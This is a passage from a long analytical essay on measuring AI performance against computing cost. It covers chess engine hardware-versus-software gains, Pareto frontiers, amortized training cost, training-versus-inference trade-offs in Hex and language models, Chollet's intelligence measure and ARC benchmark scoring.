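| Predicting how proteins fold | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2.0 | 87% |
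| Oil drilling at BP | 33 | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 13 | 85% |

The evidence is much weaker for the last two fields, protein folding and oil. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could get computing figures for only five systems. They meant to study four oil companies but dropped all except BP because they had too little data or didn't trust it. BP's figure also corrects for the fact that wells get harder to find. With fixed computing power, its success rate fell by about 14 percentage points a year, so BP had to double its computing power roughly once a year to keep the rate steady.

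They also fitted a power law, in which multiplying computing power by a fixed factor multiplies the result by another fixed factor. The logarithmic fit explained more of the variation in chess (88% against 80%) and less in Go (49% against 63%), and the two were nearly equal for protein folding. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the power law was fitted to the logarithm of the result. But the choice of fit makes little practical difference. The power law for chess has an exponent of 0.05, so doubling the result would still take about a million (2^20) times the computing power.

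Whether returns look logarithmic also depends on the unit. Chess ratings grow with the logarithm of computing power, but a rating is itself a logarithm of the odds. Ten times the computing power multiplies a program's score ratio by about 4, and twice the computing power multiplies it by 1.52. This is less than the factor of 2 that Kaufman bet on, but it is still a power law with an exponent of 0.6, which doesn't look like steeply diminishing returns.

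### Better programs and bigger machines

Thompson and colleagues attribute only 12% of the variation in chess ratings to factors other than computing power, such as better algorithms. But their programs date from 1957 to 2019, when machines and programs improved together, so a fitted line can't separate their effects. They acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they say computing power includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

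Separating the effects of better hardware and better software requires running old and new programs on equal hardware. The blog post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed testing old and new programs on both old and new machines. It recommended using the modern program that works best on a tiny computer, since the strongest program on a modern machine may perform poorly on an old one.

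Hippke had run part of this experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He had Stockfish 8 play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, and matched its speeds to those of old computers. Its rating fell from about 3400 on a modern machine to 2850 with about one 1,500th of the computing power, a loss of roughly 52 points per halving. World champion Garry Kasparov was also rated about 2850 when he lost in 1997 to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Stockfish 8 would have reached that rating on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

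In 2021, Hippke ran the opposite test, giving an old program more computing power. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster between the two versions, and an eightfold increase in computing power gained Stockfish 3 189 points. This is 50% of the 379-point gap between the versions on the general list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke therefore credited 30–50% of the progress to hardware and 50–70% to the program.

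Counting in doublings avoids having to choose between the two rating gaps. Hardware contributed three doublings and the program was worth another five, or 62% of the total. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so the program's share might differ in longer ones.

The newest Stockfish results suggest that the older program needs a larger multiple of the newer one's time to match it in longer games. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17 in games of about ten seconds, and about sixteen times as much in games of about a minute. The second figure seems to be an extrapolation, since the published matches stop at eight times, with Stockfish 14 still 46 points behind. At equal time, Stockfish 17's rating lead didn't grow in the longer games. It stayed at about 165 points with one set of openings and fell from 108 to 72 with the other.

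The two measurements differ because doubling the time adds fewer points in a longer game, so closing the same gap takes more doublings. Measuring the gap in doublings is closely related to the excess score, but its zero is an older program instead of random search. Stockfish 17 is about 2.6 doublings ahead of Stockfish 14 in the short games and 4 in the longer ones.

Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list, shows a smaller gap between old and new versions of Stockfish at longer time limits. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, leads Stockfish 9, from 2018, by 470 points at the shortest time limit, 338 at the middle one and 268 at the longest.

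It may not be possible to fully separate the gains due to software from those due to hardware. John Kominek, in a later part of *The future of computer chess*, pointed out that Stockfish's developers use what is effectively a supercomputer to build a program for laptops and phones. He argued that today's Stockfish wouldn't exist if they had only had phones to work with. So when newer software plays better on an old machine, some of the improvement comes from computing that someone did earlier on a much bigger one. This earlier computing matters far more for programs that learn by playing.

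### Curves that cross

In all of these Stockfish tests, the newer version is better at every time limit when both programs get the same time. One system dominates another if its result is at least as good at every budget and better at one or more, so the newer version dominates the older one. When one system dominates another, we can rank them without an exchange rate between results and resources, because every user with a given budget would prefer the same system.

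Chess programs built differently can have strength curves that cross, so which one is stronger can depend on the speed of the machine. Hans Berliner compared his machine HiTech with LoTech, a version without most of its chess knowledge, and got very different curves of strength against speed. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a large neural network, loses more strength than Stockfish 8 on slow machines. Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, a 1990s desktop processor, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half the computing power to match that. On fast modern hardware, programs with neural networks can beat classical ones.

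The curves of searchers A and B cross at about 10.6 million (2^23.3) steps, so a single number that ranks either one higher for all budgets will also be wrong for some of them.

Dominance ranks two of the six pairs among the four example systems. Searcher A dominates Random Search, and Searcher B dominates Fixed Rule, which never gets past 3 bits while Searcher B starts with 35. In each of the other four pairs, each system is ahead at some steps. For example, Fixed Rule beats Random Search until the eighth step, but it beats Searcher A only at the second step.

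The Pareto frontier consists of the best result at each number of steps, leaving out any that a run with fewer steps can match. For the four example systems, it follows Searcher B's curve until the two searchers' curves cross, then Searcher A's until it reaches the 100-bit ceiling at 2^50 steps. Random Search and Fixed Rule are never on it. But if we plot only the four runs from the first section, Fixed Rule is on the frontier, because none of the other runs used as few as two steps. A single run can make a system look undominated just because nobody ran its competitors with the same number of steps.

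People still want a single number. They can get one from a curve by reading off a point, measuring the slope, or taking the area underneath, which is the same as averaging over budgets.

| Number taken from the curve | Searcher A | Searcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Point: bits at 2^20 steps | 40 | 45 |
| Point: bits at 2^40 steps | 80 | 55 |
| Slope: bits per doubling | 2 | 0.5 |
| Area: average over doublings up to 2^20 steps | 20 | 40 |
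| Area: average over doublings up to 2^50 steps | 50 | 47.5 |

A score at one budget doesn't show how a program performs at other budgets, and a slope leaves out any early lead. The area under the curve uses the whole curve, but it depends on the range of budgets and how they are spaced. If every doubling counts equally, as it roughly did in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, Searcher A overtakes Searcher B only when the range extends past 2^46.7 steps, about 112 trillion. If every step counts equally, the large budgets count most in the average, and Searcher A overtakes Searcher B when the range extends past about 29 million steps.

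I think the area is the best of the three for someone who knows how often they will have each budget, because they can use those frequencies as weights. The weighted average is then their expected result. For anyone else, the weights are arbitrary, and showing the curve is more honest.

### Charting progress by result and cost

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, proposed judging AI research in this way. They objected that the usual measures cover performance but leave out the resources used to develop and run a system. These include data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computing cycles, hardware and network facilities, and development time. Different people supply these resources at different stages, and the amounts vary with how easily others can replicate a system and how general it is.

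"Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress" argues that we can recognize an advance without agreeing on how to weigh the resources a system uses, by asking whether the system expands the Pareto frontier of performance and resources. The paper applies this approach to some of those resources in two case studies, one of the AlphaGo family of game-playing programs and one of a collection of Atari video games used to test learning programs.

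In chess, both Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 would count as advances. Deep Blue reached a level that no earlier machine had reached, at great expense, and Stockfish 8 reached the same level on a cheap computer. On a chart of ratings alone, Stockfish 8 playing at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop would not count as an advance, because Deep Blue had already reached that level.

A frontier becomes less selective as the number of costs grows. Suppose two systems are equally likely to be better on each criterion, independently of the others. The chance that one beats the other on everything is 50% with one result and one cost, but 1 in 128 with one result and all seven costs on the list. Real costs tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would be higher, but a full chart would still leave most pairs of systems unranked. The frontier also doesn't measure the size of an advance, so a tiny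 saving on one cost can expand it, just as Deep Blue did.

The general idea is still used, mostly in a simpler form with two axes. Some benchmarks, including the ARC puzzles, now report a cost beside each score. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) recommends treating the state of the art as a Pareto frontier of performance and computing resources, citing a 2025 paper by Varoquaux and colleagues. It distinguishes resource-intensive progress, which gets better results from more computing, from resource-efficient progress, which gets the same results from less. It argues that the first kind gets most of the attention and that the second deserves equal recognition. A chart with only these two axes leaves out data, expert knowledge and human oversight, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also wanted to count.

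## Game and language models that train once and are used many times

Builders supply most of a system's data, expert knowledge and design work only once, however often people use the result. Yudkowsky noted in *Measuring Optimization Power* that the resources to count therefore depend on the point of view. To its programmers, he wrote, Deep Blue is "a one-time optimization cost", but from Deep Blue's own perspective it has to optimize each game anew. The Stockfish tests counted resources the second way, including a program's time during a game but not the years of work before it.

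That suits someone who already owns a chess program. Someone deciding whether to build one also needs to know what the earlier work costs.

### Spreading a one-time cost

Accountants combine the two views by amortizing, which means spreading a one-time cost over all the uses it makes possible. If training a system costs T steps, each use costs c steps, and people use it n times, then:

amortized cost = T/n + c

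Suppose training takes 2^60 steps, and the trained system can achieve 60 bits of optimization on any new problem of the same kind in 2^20 steps. Its excess score is the bits achieved minus log2 R, where R is the amortized number of steps per problem.

| Uses | Training steps per use | Steps in each use | Amortized cost | Excess score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^60 | 2^20 | about 2^60 | 0 |
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 2^50 | 2^20 | about 2^50 | 10 |
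| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 2^20 | 2^20 | 2^21 | 39 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2^20 | 2^20 | 40 |

Random search would also need about 2^60 steps to get 60 bits, so someone with a single problem gains nothing by training the system. Someone with a thousand problems needs only about a thousandth as many steps per answer as random search would. At first, each doubling of the uses adds one bit to the score. The score levels off at around 2^40 uses, where the uses together start to take more steps than the training did. Searcher A scored 20, so this system ranks above it only if people use the system more than about a million times, although its program is the same however often they use it.

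Amortizing can penalize built-in knowledge much less than Levin's measure does. Levin's measure subtracted 35 bits from Searcher B's score for its head start, because it multiplies the effort of finding a program by the running time. Suppose the designers found the same knowledge in a separate search of 2^35 steps. Even if Searcher B runs only once, that search adds just 3% to the trillion steps of its run, and its excess score stays at about 15.

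*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) uses a fuller version of the formula for AI systems. It adds the resources spent on updates and lets the resources spent per use vary from one query to the next. Development includes training, building any program that checks the answers, and trying out configurations.

Nobody knows in advance how many times, n, a model will be used. A model that a company withdraws after a week has a far higher amortized cost than an identical one that stays in service for years.

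### Training against search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search during play a given amount of training can replace. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Its rules are simple and its board is easy to resize.

His players learned with AlphaZero, an algorithm that starts from random play and improves by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations improves on them. The network then trains on the resulting games, which makes its next suggestions better.

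Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having them play each other in about 700 million games. He could set the zero of his ratings at perfect play because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

As training increased, the best ratings on every board stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase, and levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven.

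While ratings were rising, a Hex player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones noted that the same thing happens in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Each player is in effect running a random search, and the one with twice the budget makes two thirds of the draws, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest number. Jones speculated that Hex might work the same way, with each player having a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but he did not have enough evidence to treat the match as more than a coincidence.

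The models normally searched 64 positions per move. Jones varied this from 1 to 512 on the 9×9 board, without further training. To reach the same rating, a model with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search during play, until the search was down to a single position.

This surprised him because he had thought that the same improvement in play would take much less computation during a game than during training. His explanation was that a search during a game only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all positions.

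By his exchange rate, training a player ten times as long takes an additional 9T and cuts the search in every game by 14/15. This reduces total compute once all the games together would otherwise have used more than about 9.6T of search. Someone who wants to play a few games should therefore train less and search more, and a company with millions of players should do the opposite.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, repeated and extended the Hex experiments. The exchange rate between training and search depended on how good the player was. For weak players, ten times as much training replaced about 40 times as much search, but for strong players, 40 times as much training replaced only about 13 times as much search. Near perfect play, the two could no longer be traded, because a bigger network alone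 couldn't get within about 500 points of perfection.

Ratings in Connect Four and Pentago also rise with the logarithm of training compute, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

### Training against answering in language models

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, and generating text takes roughly two per parameter for each token. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that running a model once takes about the square root of the number of operations used to train it, though individual models vary a lot. A model trained with 10^25 operations would then need about 3 × 10^12 to generate one token, so generating three trillion tokens would take about as many operations as training it.

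That is fewer tokens than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, which is three trillion a month.

Many researchers therefore leave training out of the resources they count. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), which compares models for translation, gives the usual justification that training happens only once and heavy use soon takes more resources than training did. But its results show that training also affects the resources needed to run a model. When allowed to reason, a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to translate without writing out its reasoning wrote 2.5 times as much text as one trained with reasoning, and the extra text didn't improve the translations.

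A developer can sometimes lower total spending by spending more on training. Suppose spending ten times as much on training lets a developer spend a tenth as much on running the model, without making its answers worse. A developer who spends 1 unit on training and 100 on running can then switch to 10 units on each, which lowers the total from 101 to 20.

More generally, suppose that using 1% more resources for training reduces the resources needed to run the model by a%. The total is smallest when 1% of the training resources equals a% of the running resources, because a small change in training then no longer reduces the total. Training then takes a share a/(a + 1) of the total. This is Omohundro's resource balance principle applied to training and running.

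The share depends only weakly on the exchange rate. The table gives average rates calculated from three of these studies. The last row comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which compared models' published scores on difficult science questions.

| Setting | Study | Running cost that ten times the training replaces | Cheapest share for training |
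|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 board | Jones | 15 times | 54% |
| Hex, weak players | Villalobos and Atkinson | 40 times | 62% |
| Hex, strong players | Villalobos and Atkinson | 5 times | 41% |
| Smaller language model, trained on more text | Villalobos and Atkinson | 4 times | 37% |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | Villalobos and Atkinson | 100 times | 67% |
| Many attempts, answers expensive to check | Villalobos and Atkinson | 28 times | 59% |
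| Science questions | Ruiloba Portilla | 14 times | 54% |

Training should take about a third to two thirds of the total in every row, even though the exchange rates range from 4 to 100. Epoch AI concluded that developers should spend comparable amounts on training models and running them, unless they have already used up the known ways of exchanging one for the other. Most of these exchanges work only over a roughly tenfold range of training.

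Actual spending varies more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models, so research and development took 60% of the total. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, it took 79% and 95% over parts of the same year. Research computing presumably includes experiments that never led to a product, and young companies have fewer users to spread its cost over.

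Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate for science questions as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. But the token counts behind it, 1.6 million for the less trained models and 111,300 for models with ten times the training, differ by a factor of 14. The difference in computation is probably smaller still, because less trained models tend to have fewer parameters and so use less computation per token.

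The exchange rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger of which had nine times as much training. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Emadi reviewed research published up to September 2026 and also found no single exchange rate that holds across tasks.

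*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is about how to train a model that will make many attempts at each question. The usual rule, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. This makes the best use of training compute but doesn't count the compute used to answer questions.

With the same compute, a model a tenth the size of a larger one can make ten attempts at a question for each attempt by the larger model. If the larger model answers correctly 15% of the time and the smaller one 2%, ten attempts by the smaller model include a correct answer 18% of the time, so it is the better choice. If the smaller model answered correctly only 1% of the time, ten attempts would include a correct answer 10% of the time, and the larger model would be better. A smaller model can also train on more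 text with the same compute, which raises its chance of success per attempt.

Roberts and colleagues fitted formulas for this to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. On eight sets of questions, the best models for repeated attempts were much smaller, and trained on far more text per parameter, than under the Chinchilla rule. The team then trained models of this kind, and at a range of running budgets they did better than models that followed the rule. All of these models were tiny by current standards, so applying the result to large models is an extrapolation.

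A question counted as solved if any attempt was right. This is random search with the trained model as the baseline, and it assumes that someone can recognize the right answer. Emadi points out that users receive one answer, so the resources spent picking it out should be counted too.

### Whether the cost per answer lasts

Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They train models to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct solutions. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argued that most of the benefit comes from the longer reasoning, which requires more computation for every answer.

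His main evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Letting the model reason 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take about 10,000 times as much.

Early reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training, but Ord estimated that their best results needed about 30 times as much computing per answer. These per-answer costs "can't be made up in volume" because, in the formula for amortized cost, T/n shrinks toward zero as n grows but c stays the same. Multiplying c by 30 lowers the highest excess score a system can reach by about five bits.

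Ord's conclusion about training is probably too pessimistic. He cites Jones for the claim that matching 100 times as much training takes about 1,000 times as much computing per answer, but Jones's rate is 15 times as much computing per answer for each tenfold increase in training, which gives 225 times. Ord inferred that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT models would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. With Jones's rate, the same reasoning gives about 50,000 times as much, which is still impractical once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of the training budget.

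Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* observes that each further percentage point on a benchmark takes exponentially more computing, which makes it hard to distinguish o1's improvement from brute force. But the shape of the curve can't show whether a system is using brute force, because Searcher A and Searcher B also gain a fixed amount with each doubling, and both are far ahead of Random Search in their runs.

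In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepted much of Ord's argument but doubted that the burden would last. The main example is a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of three in eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of five in a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10.

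If costs fall by a factor of ten a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warned that the decline might slow and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models. It also thought that the chart had too little data to support Ord's figure of 10,000, and that training methods had probably improved since o1. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching given scores on a combined index of benchmarks fell much faster, by a median factor of 73 a year, but this estimate depends heavily on which scores one includes.

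Part of the decline comes from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model's low running cost depends on the earlier training of the large one. Counting only the small model's own training would make it look like a much more efficient learner than it is, just as testing Stockfish on a phone leaves out the supercomputer its developers used.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared the cost of AI systems with the cost of people doing the same work, using tasks from the research group METR. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. At that length, the ratio of AI cost to human cost hadn't risen from one leading model to the next, whereas Ord had found moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising. Even when AI spending was limited to 1/32 of the human cost,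 the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months.

### Childhood, culture and evolution

Comparisons like Redwood Research's count the time people spend working, but not the many years they spent learning as children before doing any paid work.

A brain uses about 20 watts, so over an 18-year childhood it uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours. Someone who then works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years works 72,000 hours, and spreading the childhood energy over those hours adds 44 watts. The amortized power is about 64 watts instead of 20, which lowers a logarithmic score by only 1.7 bits. If including parents and teachers made the childhood energy ten times as large, the reduction would be 4.5 bits.

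A trained AI model can be copied, whereas a person's education is used for only one lifetime. Epoch AI calls this advantage "train-once-deploy-many". Developers can justify using tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, when each running copy needs only a few dozen, because all the copies share the training cost. If a tenfold increase in training compute is worth as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used to run the model, doubling the chips for both quadruples the total output. Counting training resources in an intelligence measure therefore matters much less for a widely used model than for one built for a single job.

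Culture can be partly copied. Newton and Leibniz worked out calculus once, and their effort is negligible when divided among everyone who has used it since. But each student still has to spend months learning it, while a copy of a trained model already has what the original learned.

Language models take even more from culture, because people wrote most of the text they learn from. Epoch AI puts the training text of a modern model at around 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words. At a thousand words an hour, writing that much would take 7.5 billion hours, or about four million working years. Neither Emadi's formula nor the companies' accounts include this work, except where a developer has to buy the text.

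Evolution is the largest training process that could be counted among an optimizer's resources. Yudkowsky's case for rating human engineers above natural selection depends on not counting natural selection's 10^44 experiments among the engineers' resources. If a single engineer got the 30 bits from a thousand prototypes, counting those experiments too would lower the engineer's score from 0.03 bits per prototype to 3 × 10^(−43) bits per trial, far below natural selection's 10^(−35).

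If we instead divide the experiments among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, each person's share is 10^33, and the engineer scores about 3,000 times as high as natural selection. The ranking therefore depends on how many people we divide the experiments among.

Even when divided among many problems, the resources are too large for the excess score. The base-two logarithm of 10^33 is about 110, more than the 100 bits available in the example space. If a person solved a million problems in a lifetime and the resources were divided among them, that person would still have to get about 90 bits on each problem to match random search.

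There are two better reasons to leave evolution out. First, evolution also produced livers, immune systems and millions of other species, and there is no obvious way to decide what share of the resources it used should count toward human thought. Second, if those resources count toward humans, they also count toward the machines humans build, because Deep Blue's programmers wouldn't have existed without evolution. The resources would then appear on both sides of any comparison between humans and machines.

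### Who should pay

Emadi thinks that whether to count the cost of training depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to use an existing model can ignore that cost because the money is already spent. Someone comparing two technologies from start to finish should include it. Emadi considers both calculations useful if researchers report them separately.

Ord, by contrast, thinks longer reasoning helps a model by giving it more time to solve a problem, "rather than by increasing its intelligence", while training makes it more intelligent. By this standard, we should compare models at the same running cost, and o1 was no more intelligent when it scored 80% than when it scored 20%. This fits the ordinary view that extra time in an exam doesn't make a student cleverer, but it makes the result depend on the time limit, as Tyler's objection to plain bits did.

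Two other proposals don't require knowing n. Kosoy's complexity measure includes the logarithm of the time spent preparing a policy, and this term stays the same however often the policy is used. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, counts a system's prior knowledge and experience against it instead of the steps that went into acquiring them.

We could also count the training steps against the training procedure instead of the trained system, which is close to Yampolskiy's idea that intelligence is the ability to design efficient algorithms. In the worked example, we would then count only the trained system's 2^20 steps per problem, and it would score 40. We would count the 2^60 training steps against the training procedure and judge it by the system it produced. The procedure's score would still depend on n, because training saves no work until there is a second problem to solve.

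## Chollet's measure and the price of a solved ARC puzzle

François Chollet's measure doesn't depend on how often people use a system, because it counts the information a system uses, not the computing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that we can learn little about a machine from its skill at a task. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things the same way, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, he wrote, developers can "buy" any level of skill. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills.

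### The formula

Chollet starts with a set of tasks and chooses, for each one, a level of skill that counts as solving it. A system's intelligence is then:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ P_C · GD / (P + E) ]

The sum runs over every course of training, C, after which the system solves the task.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | the value of solving the task |
| θ | the level of skill that counts as solving it |
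| P_C | the probability of that course of training |
| P | priors, the share of the solution the system contains before training |
| E | experience, the relevant new information it receives in training |
| GD | generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that fitting the training data doesn't supply |

The last three quantities are fractions of H(S), the length in bits of the shortest program S that solves the task. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X. F is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

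P = [H(S) − H(S | untrained system)] / H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)] / H(S), summed over the steps of training

GD = H(S | F, untrained system) / H(S)

Chollet illustrates GD with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". A very short program can fit both by labeling only points above zero "true". That program fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

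Suppose a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and four invented systems all end up with it. Let ω · θ be 1.

| System | P | E | GD | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Well-prepared learner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and E add up to at least about 1 in every row, because a system that ends up with all of S must have either started with each part or received it. The slow learner's E is higher because data it failed to absorb the first time counts again when it is repeated. The well-prepared learner needs little data but scores low because its built-in knowledge left little to generalize. The village idiot who knows a bank password is an example of the last row.

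Levin's measure penalizes a program for its full length, whereas Chollet's barely penalizes knowledge that is irrelevant to the task. Under Chollet's measure, a language model's knowledge of French history hardly affects its score on a puzzle about coloured shapes.

### Free computing

H depends on a program's length, not its running time, so Chollet's formula doesn't count computation. Suppose one system tries every possible program until one works, as in Tyler's exhaustive search, and another finds the same program immediately. If both start with the same knowledge and receive the same data, they get the same score.

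Chollet knew that his formula left out computing, and he listed other kinds of efficiency that could be added to it: the computing a system needs to learn, the computing its finished programs need to run, time, energy and risk. He thought that efficiency with information was the most useful target for AI research in 2019, and that it is often a proxy for efficiency with energy and risk.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for real systems, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet considered it impractical even to measure a system's prior knowledge in full. He recommended comparing systems that start with similar knowledge and built a test on that principle.

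### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 examples of an input grid and the output grid it should become. The solver has to work out the rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and apply it to a new input. The answer must be right in every cell, and the original version allowed three tries.

The puzzles assume only knowledge that people are probably born with or acquire very early, such as the idea of an object, small numbers, and inside and outside. They use no words or cultural symbols. Every solver sees the same few examples, and no two puzzles share a rule. ARC therefore tries to hold P and E roughly constant and counts the solved puzzles, instead of dividing by P + E.

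Bits of optimization would be a poor score for this test. The median grid is 9 cells by 10, and each cell can have any of ten colours, so a correct answer of that size counts as 299 bits whether the rule is trivial or very hard to see.

Holding knowledge constant didn't stop people from relying on computing power instead. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet founded ARC Prize with Mike Knoop to run the contests and test commercial models.

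### Cost beside the score

Contest organisers can limit computing. One contest allowed each entry $50 to solve 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents a puzzle. Commercial models have no such limit. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on the first version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, at $200 a puzzle. With more computing, it scored 88% at over $1,000 a puzzle. A ranking by score alone would put the second run ahead without showing that it cost more than five times as much.

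ARC Prize now plots cost per task against score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects the same model's results at different reasoning levels into a performance curve, and notes that these curves typically flatten as the model thinks longer.

The table gives some results on ARC-AGI-1. All but the last row come from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best?* and from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). ARC Prize verified the last row in 2026.

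| Model | Date | Score | Cost per task | Percentage points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | December 2024 | 75% | $200 | 0.4 |
| o3-preview, more computing | December 2024 | 88% | over $1,000 | under 0.1 |
| Grok 3 Mini (low) | mid-2025 | 16.5% | $0.0099 | 1,667 |
| Grok 4 Fast | November 2025 | 48.5% | $0.031 | 1,565 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.493 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% | $0.52 | 188 |

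Dividing score by cost would put Grok 3 Mini first, although it failed five out of six puzzles. ARC Prize reports the two numbers separately, so readers can see that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro for three more cents.

The price per puzzle of a 75% score fell from $200 to 49 cents in eleven months, a factor of about 400. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, which costs 64 cents at the rate ARC Prize later paid its human testers, about $77 an hour, so the best models now cost about as much as a person.

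Some of the fall in price may reflect extra experience, which the cost per task leaves out. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the leading models have trained on ARC data or close imitations. In a test of Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning named the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. A developer could also have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. In Chollet's formula, such training raises P and lowers GD. A model could therefore become cheaper per puzzle but less intelligent by his definition, because its developer had spent more on training.

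ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes. In mid-2025, Claude Opus 4 scored highest among the commercial models ARC Prize listed, with 8.6% at $1.93 a task. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 4.9% at $7.55 a task, lower than o3 scored at $0.83. Later that year, a team from Nvidia won the ARC contest with 24%, using a small model trained on artificial puzzles. ARC Prize describes such entries as purpose-built for its contest, so part of their low cost again comes from earlier preparation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026, at a slightly higher cost than earlier models with similar scores.

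### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy introduction. ARC Prize chose a single cost to count, the number of actions. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official rule for a completed level:

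level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the number a person needed. An uncompleted level scores zero. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the first-time players who completed the level by number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place among either four or five players. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow 132% for a level, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115% as the maximum.)

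| Actions, if a person needs 10 | Level score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 115% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average of the game scores.

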